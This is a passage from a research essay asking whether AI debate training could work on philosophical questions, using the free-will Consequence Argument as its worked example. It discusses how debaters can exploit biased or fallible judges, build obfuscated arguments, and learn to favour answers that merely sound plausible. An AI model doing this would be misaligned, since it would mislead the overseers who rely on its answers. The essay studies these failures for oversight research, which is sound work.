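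Raw agreement, the percentage of cases in which judges agree, can be misleading when one side usually wins. Suppose two judges each prefer the trained model's answer in 90% of comparisons. Even if their choices were unrelated, they would agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). In the research-plan study, the trained models won most comparisons with the originals. Raw agreement reached 87%, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was between 0.04 and 0.12 for some pairs that included Claude.

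Disagreement between judges shows that at least one is wrong, but not which. Judges can also agree on a wrong answer, and the wrong answers produced by Zhou's training also became more likely to pass a panel of judges from three developers. Zhou explains that if every judge is more likely to accept answers that look more plausible, no way of counting their votes will reject a mistake that looks plausible to all of them.

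### Consistency

Some checks on a judge need no outside opinion. Its verdict shouldn't depend on which side speaks first or how an argument is worded, and if it does, the reward contains errors that debaters can exploit. Swapping the debaters' sides, as Arnesen and colleagues did in their tournament, can help show why a side won. If the same debater wins both times, it is more persuasive than its opponent whichever answer it defends. If the same answer wins both times, it may be correct or just match the judge's opinion.

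Models can also be checked for logical consistency. ACCoRD, another benchmark from Cooper's group, tests whether a model's beliefs and preferences fit together. For example, a model shouldn't rate two claims as more likely to both be true than either one alone. The benchmark has nearly 14,000 such constraints, and the researchers checked and approved 567 of them by hand. A model that breaks many constraints is a poor guide to the questions involved, but a model can satisfy them and still be badly wrong. It passes the test above if it gives a 5% probability that fish feel pain and 4% that both fish and crabs do, and it also passes if it gives 95% and 90%.

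The untrained Qwen judge in *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* hardly changed its ratings when the researchers paraphrased the critiques. Yet it gave scores of 0.9 or more to 29% of the model-written critiques that an expert had scored at 0.1 or below, compared with 10% of equally weak critiques by people. The judge would therefore have done very well on a rewording test, which would hardly have revealed the overrating. The 29% may be higher than in ordinary use, because other judge models had helped to select the model-written critiques, partly for being easy to overrate. After fine-tuning on expert grades, the judge gave none of these critiques such a high score.

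## What would have to be true for debate training to work on philosophical questions?

A developer with no answer key can still ask whether philosophy meets the conditions that made debate work elsewhere. The successful experiments relied on five:

- The question had a right answer.
- The debaters could reduce their disagreement to a step the judge could check.
- The critic noticed mistakes that the judge missed.
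- The judge's errors did not all favour one side.
- Training led the proposer towards honest arguments, or close enough to improve its answers.

### A right answer to find

Theories of debate usually take a true answer for granted. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, a judge counts as valid only if every question has exactly one answer that a proposer can defend against all possible replies. That answer is true by definition, and the debaters make a mistake whenever the proposer gives the other answer. If a skilled proposer could get the judge to accept either "yes" or "no", there would be no true answer under the theory and no way to count mistakes.

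Philosophical questions can lack a unique answer because people use the words differently. One example is whether free will is compatible with determinism, the thesis that the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. The philosopher Peter van Inwagen, who thinks they are incompatible, defines free will as sometimes being able to do either of two incompatible things. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* notes that many theorists now use "compatibilism" for a claim about moral responsibility. In a 2009 survey, 59.1% of the philosophers who responded accepted or leaned towards compatibilism. In *Thinking about Free Will*, van Inwagen suspects that many of them did not mean that determinism is compatible with the ability to act otherwise. A developer who used the survey as an answer key would be mixing up at least two questions.

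Debaters can remove this kind of ambiguity by agreeing on a definition, and the rules can make them keep to it. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes a rule called cross-examination. Whenever a debater makes a statement, the program saves a copy of that debater, and the opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant. The copy doesn't know which point the debate turned to next, so it can't choose the meaning that would be most convenient there.

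Definitions do not help if people disagree about what matters. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* sets out the argument a developer would need to make before relying on a debate-trained research agent, and it excludes questions that involve value judgements. For the questions it covers, it replaces truth with the answers from an imaginary process that produces every possible argument and counterargument and has a simulated human judge decide every branch. This process is too large to run, but a good debate should reach the same answers. The sketch then assumes that most of those answers would be true.

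Debate training on philosophical questions relies on the risky assumption that careful judges would agree after hearing every argument. If two such judges still disagreed about free will, debate could reproduce only one judge's conclusion.

### Reducing a dispute to one step

In recursive debate, the debaters keep narrowing their disagreement until the judge can settle what is left. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* gives the example of a large change to a computer program. The critic says that one function returns a wrong value. The proposer traces the function step by step, and the critic disputes a single step, which calls a library of existing code. The proposer cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that a different version is installed. The judge can now settle the dispute by looking up the version number, without understanding the rest of the program.

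Debate training can work on philosophical questions only if the honest debater can find the faulty step in a dishonest argument. Barnes and Christiano tested debate with human debaters and judges, and found that dishonest debaters could often build arguments that both sides knew were wrong, but neither could find the error. They called these obfuscated arguments.

Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has factored. A quick test proves it is not prime. The dishonest debater picks some number *X* and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below *X* and none above it. At least one of these claims is false, but a debater who could reliably identify a false one could also factor the number. The honest debater can only say there must be an error somewhere, and the dishonest debater can say the same about the proof that the test works.

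Because the two arguments look so different, Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a judge, but they could construct less obvious versions for every physics question they were studying. To build one, a debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if their answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if their answer is wrong, argues from that subclaim, and repeats. After enough rounds, the debater is either defending something true or has collected so many false assumptions that they can easily defend something false.

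Many philosophical arguments are short enough for a judge to read every step, so they leave less room for this trick. Knowledge that doesn't break into steps may be a harder problem. Barnes and Christiano point out that experts can often be justifiably 90% confident of an answer even when they can't write out an argument a layperson could check. They may rely on concepts they trust from long experience. A philosopher who has thought through hundreds of cases about promises might rightly sense that a new theory will fail, but would lose a debate that required a proof.

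### Why fragile arguments lose

Prover-estimator debate, which Guan and Hou tried to train, is meant to stop obfuscated arguments from winning. The estimator assigns probabilities to the prover's subclaims, and the prover earns a reward only by picking a probability that is wrong and saying whether it is too high or too low. The estimator therefore does not have to find the false subclaim.

Suppose the prover offers ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. The prover picks one and says that 90% is too low, and a judge then decides whether the subclaim is true. The prover gains 0.1 if it is true and loses 0.9 if it is false, so its average gain from this obfuscated argument is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

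But an estimator can also cast a little doubt on every step of a correct argument, so the protocol's guarantee for honest provers requires arguments to be stable. An argument is *ρ*-stable if, for every *ε*, the conclusion changes with probability at most *ρε* when each subclaim has at most probability *ε* of getting the wrong answer.

The paper's example is a claim that most studies support a drug. If two-thirds of the studies are favourable, a quarter of the favourable ones would have to be flawed to remove the majority. When each favourable study has probability *ε* of being flawed, the probability that a quarter of them are flawed is at most 4*ε*, so *ρ* is 4 no matter how many studies there are.

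A deductive argument that needs all of its *q* premises is more fragile. Errors could fall on different premises on different occasions, so the chance that at least one premise is wrong can be as high as *qε*, which makes *ρ* equal to *q*. If each subclaim has a 5% chance of error, the conclusion about the drug is wrong at most 20% of the time, but an argument with eight premises could fail 40% of the time. The protocol saves work over checking the full argument when *ρ* is much smaller than *q*, so it suits a philosophical case built from many separate considerations better than one that needs every premise to be true.

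The protocol rejects unstable arguments, whether or not their conclusions are true. This is sensible for safety, but a philosopher using such a system might find that it rejects many arguments. The guarantee also assumes that an honest prover knows the right answer to every subclaim and that human judgment is correct at the last step.

An earlier version of the paper defined stability with conditional probabilities, which made its main theorem wrong. Three of its authors later found the error, and the July 2026 version corrects it.

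### An argument about free will

Van Inwagen's Consequence Argument shows what a judge might be able to check in a real philosophical dispute. Hausmann (2025), in *How to Make Beta Better*, sets out the version from 1983. Write N*p* for "*p* is true, and no one has, or ever had, any choice about whether *p*". The argument uses two rules:

- **Alpha:** if *p* is necessarily true, then N*p*.
- **Beta:** if N*p*, and N(if *p* then *q*), then N*q*.

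Let *P*₀ describe the whole state of the world before there were any people, let *L* be the laws of nature, and let *P* be any truth, such as that Tim will drink three martinis tonight. The argument then runs as follows:

1. If determinism is true, it is necessary that if *P*₀ and *L* are true, so is *P*.
2. So it is necessary that if *P*₀, then (if *L* then *P*).
3. By Alpha, no one has a choice about that.
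4. No one has a choice about *P*₀, because it is in the distant past.
5. By Beta, no one has a choice about whether, if *L*, then *P*.
6. No one has a choice about *L*, because no one can change the laws of nature.
7. By Beta, no one has a choice about *P*.

If determinism is true, then, Tim has no choice about the third martini, and nobody has a choice about anything.

In 1996, Thomas McKay and David Johnson argued against Beta. They showed that Alpha and Beta together imply a principle called agglomeration, which says that if no one has a choice about *p* and no one has a choice about *q*, then no one has a choice about their both being true. They then imagined someone who could have tossed a coin but didn't. The coin did not land heads, and no one could have made it land heads. The same is true of tails. But the person did have a choice about whether the coin landed neither way, because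 tossing it would have made that false. Agglomeration is therefore false, and since Alpha is very hard to doubt, we have to reject Beta.

This is close to ideal for debate, because a computer could check the six-line derivation of agglomeration and the judge can follow the coin case without a view about free will. *The Consequence Argument*, a set of teaching notes, says that van Inwagen acknowledged the problem in 2000.

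Van Inwagen also repaired the argument. In the new version, a truth is "untouchable" if no one has ever been able to do anything such that, if they did it, the truth *might* be false. If someone tossed the coin, it might land heads, so "the coin does not land heads" is no longer untouchable. The counterexample therefore fails. A judge can check this too, by applying the new definition to the coin.

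### What stayed in dispute

Philosophers still disagree about how much the coin case proved. *Revisiting McKay and Johnson's counterexample to (β)* (2022) argues that Beta is valid on the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's theory of "if" statements. On that theory, either the coin would have landed heads if tossed, or it would not have. If it would have, the person could have made it land heads by tossing it, and so had a choice about whether it did. The same reasoning applies to tails. So whether the refutation works depends partly on a dispute in logic that isn't about free will.

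The repair also gave compatibilists more reason to reject the argument's premises. *A Strengthening of the Consequence Argument for Incompatibilism* explains that the premises are weaker if "no choice" means that no one could act so that the truth *would* be false, but that this reading is open to counterexamples. The "might" reading avoids the counterexamples by making the premises stronger.

Hausmann argues that the revised rule follows from a standard logic of "if" statements. Van Inwagen accepted the rule but was much less sure of it than of the original, which had once seemed nearly certain. Hausmann admits that the new definition has strange results. For example, if Bart the barber is shaving himself, he counts as able to falsify every falsehood, including "2 + 2 = 5". The philosopher David Lewis thought a technical term need not match ordinary usage as long as it serves its purpose.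 But Benjamin Schnieder held that much of the argument's appeal comes from how intuitively plausible its premises seem, and he wanted to assess it without a technical term that departs from ordinary understanding. A judge can confirm the result about Bart in a few lines, but cannot confirm whether that result is a problem for the definition.

| Move | What a judge could check | What stayed open |
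|---|---|---|
| Deriving agglomeration from Alpha and Beta | A six-line proof | Nothing |
| The coin case | One everyday example | Which theory of "if" statements is right |
| Changing "would" to "might" | The new definition, applied to the coin | Whether the premises are still plausible |
| Hausmann's defence of the new rule | A formal proof from stated principles | Whether to accept the principles |
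| The claim that no one can affect the past or the laws | No smaller step that both sides accept | Most of the original dispute |

The deduction in *Ginet's Principle* (van Inwagen, 2025) is straightforward, and the argument depends almost entirely on two assumptions. Roughly, they are that nothing anyone is able to do might result in different laws of nature, and that nothing anyone is able to do might result in a world that never shares a momentary state with the actual one.

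Compatibilists can reject at least one of these. Suppose the past and the laws determine that Tim will have three martinis. A compatibilist may still say that Tim can stop at two. Van Inwagen replies that Tim would then be able to do something he will do only if something causally impossible happens first. But he also gives the compatibilist a good answer. It may be determined that a window will never break, yet it would still break if a brick hit it. Tim's ability could be real in the same way, although it is determined that he won't use it.

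Van Inwagen doesn't think either side can refute the other here, and says philosophers can instead "count the costs". Yet in the same paper he refutes an argument for his own side. Richard Taylor argued that no one can obey the command to prevent something that is determined to happen, so no one has the ability to prevent it. Van Inwagen points out that no one can obey the command "do something you are not actually going to do" either, so Taylor's reasoning would mean that no one is ever able to act otherwise, even if determinism is false. A judge could easily check that comparison.

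In the competition mathematics, a critic who exposed a serious mistake often gave the judge good reason to reject the answer. The coin case gave good reason to reject van Inwagen's 1983 argument but much less reason to reject its conclusion, which he went on to defend in another way. A judge could therefore use the coin case to decide whether that argument works, but not whether free will is compatible with determinism.

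### When the critic sees more

Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked what the critic said. Counterexamples in philosophy seem to fit this well, because they are often hard to think of and easy to follow. Van Inwagen was almost certain of Beta in 1983. *A Strengthening of the Consequence Argument for Incompatibilism* credits David Widerker with a counterexample to it published in 1987. The coin case followed in 1996, and a reader can understand it in a minute.

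It is less clear which side understands more when the dispute is about a basic premise. Van Inwagen reports philosopher Ted Warfield's impression that most analytic philosophers who had worked on free will were incompatibilists, while most analytic philosophers overall were compatibilists. The specialists may have noticed something the others had missed, or people who already find determinism threatening may be more likely to specialise in free will. Without an answer key, a developer would face the same puzzle when a critic disagreed with its judge.

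### Errors that point the same way

The safety case sketch assumes that a judge's random errors will cancel out over a long training run, so it focuses mainly on systematic errors. An example from *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* helps show why the difference matters.

The same yes-or-no answer is correct in every round, but the debaters don't know which it is. Each round has four possible exchanges, and the judge gives the true answer after three of them. The debaters don't know which exchange misleads the judge, and it can change from round to round. If the debaters cooperate, they can learn the answer with fewer than nine mistakes on average, however many rounds they play.

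Now suppose that in a third of the rounds, chosen at random, the judge gives the false answer whatever the debaters write. The probability of a true verdict falls to ¾ × ⅔ = ½. The verdicts are then no better than coin tosses, and the debaters can't learn the answer from them with any strategy. If the verdicts in those rounds were reversed instead, some wrong verdicts would become right, and 7 in 12 would be true. The debaters could then slowly work out the answer by seeing which verdict was more common.

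More generally, let *d* be the most mistakes the best fixed strategy would make with a perfect judge. The paper proves that for every *d*, in some cases, *k* corrupted verdicts lead to a number of mistakes proportional to *k* × *d*. In ordinary learning, where the learner sees an answer after each question and *k* of those answers are wrong, good methods make only slightly more than *k* mistakes in the long run. Debaters are more vulnerable because they see only the verdicts and never the true answers.

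Human judges of philosophy can favor one side. When van Inwagen first tried to publish his argument against compatibilism, journals kept rejecting it, and he says the referees all thought its conclusion was known to be false. They may have been right, but a judge who assumes the conclusion is false will reject good and bad arguments for it alike. A model trained with such referees as judges would learn to defend compatibilism whether or not it was true.

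The safety case sketch suggests letting debaters block kinds of claims that people are known to misjudge. Developers could identify some of these from research on human biases, but in philosophy, whether an intuition is a bias is often part of the dispute. Someone who finds it obvious that no one could have affected the distant past may be making a systematic error or noticing something true. Testing the judges on mathematics would not settle which, because results there may not carry over, as the sketch says.

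### Finding the honest strategy

Even with a good judge, training has to find the arguments that should win, and the sketch gives one reason this could take a very long time. A model may know something through rules of thumb learned from its training data, and turning that knowledge into a deductive argument might require an enormous tree of subclaims. This problem is probably common in philosophy, where people often form a view of a case before they can say what justifies it.

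Competition between debaters might not be the best way to search for correct answers. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* constructs a case in which two opponents, each minimising its avoidable losses, can get half the answers wrong, while two cooperating debaters make at most one mistake. But cooperation works there because both debaters are already trying to find the truth, and a developer who could rely on that would have much less need for debate.

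More thorough training helps only if the reward is good. The sketch calls for evidence that the debaters haven't overlooked any strategy that would earn much more reward, and notes that this is far less useful if the reward is wrong. If a judge favours compatibilism, a debater that has explored every strategy will have found the best ways to exploit that preference.

### Three views of what debate could do

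These conditions are consistent with quite different expectations about philosophy.

**Debate can make progress through the parts that judges can check.** This is the hope behind recursive debate, and the safety case sketch explicitly proposes using the method on questions that no one can verify, although it excludes questions of value. The history of the Consequence Argument offers some support. A coin-toss example showed that a rule van Inwagen had been nearly sure of was wrong, and a simple comparison refuted Taylor's argument. If a model could produce thousands of such objections, it might show that many positions depend on unnoticed mistakes. The surviving arguments could then form a stable case together, as the drug studies do, even if none was decisive alone. This would fail if the arguments on both sides all depended on the same few disputed premises, which is roughly what happened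 with free will.

**Debate improves arguments without settling conclusions.** Van Inwagen's remark about counting costs concerned philosophy, not model training, but it fits this view well. So does Hausmann's aim of letting both sides stop arguing about whether the argument is valid and turn to its premises. After decades of work, compatibilists and incompatibilists know much better what they are committed to, but they still disagree. A model that could explain those commitments clearly would be very useful, even without special insight into which side was right. A developer who held this view should reward critics for finding flaws in an argument, and should not base anyone's reward on the judge's opinion of the conclusion.

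The main difficulty with this view is that it separates arguments from conclusions too sharply. Learning that a position has an unexpected drawback is a reason to become less confident in it. Van Inwagen likes to think that his 1983 book helped make incompatibilism more common. If better arguments tend to move people towards the truth, debate could gradually improve conclusions without ever proving one. But fashion and skilled advocates also change opinions, and we can't tell these causes apart by counting converts.

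**If nothing corrects the judge, debate rewards whatever sounds plausible.** Barnes and Christiano say the basic problem with training on questions that have no known answers is that almost any incentive is likely to favour the answer that sounds plausible to the supervisor over the one the model believes is best. They were developing debate as a remedy but could not fix the problem of obfuscated arguments. Kenton and colleagues expect debate training without restrictions on the debaters to usually lead to judge hacking, even in mathematics.

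On philosophical questions, this could get worse as the debaters improve. At first, a proposer can win more often by removing contradictions and invalid steps that the critic would otherwise expose. Once those are gone, the judge has to choose between premises it cannot check, and the debaters can earn more reward only by making one of them more appealing. The model's arguments would then be better in every way a judge can verify, which would make its conclusions more persuasive whether or not they were true.

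A defender of debate can reply that human philosophers also have to rely on what seems plausible, and that an opponent at least has a reason to point out when a premise only sounds good. This reply is strongest when the opponent can offer an example like the coin case. If the opponent can only make the rival premise sound better, both debaters are appealing to the same judgment that training has taught them to exploit.
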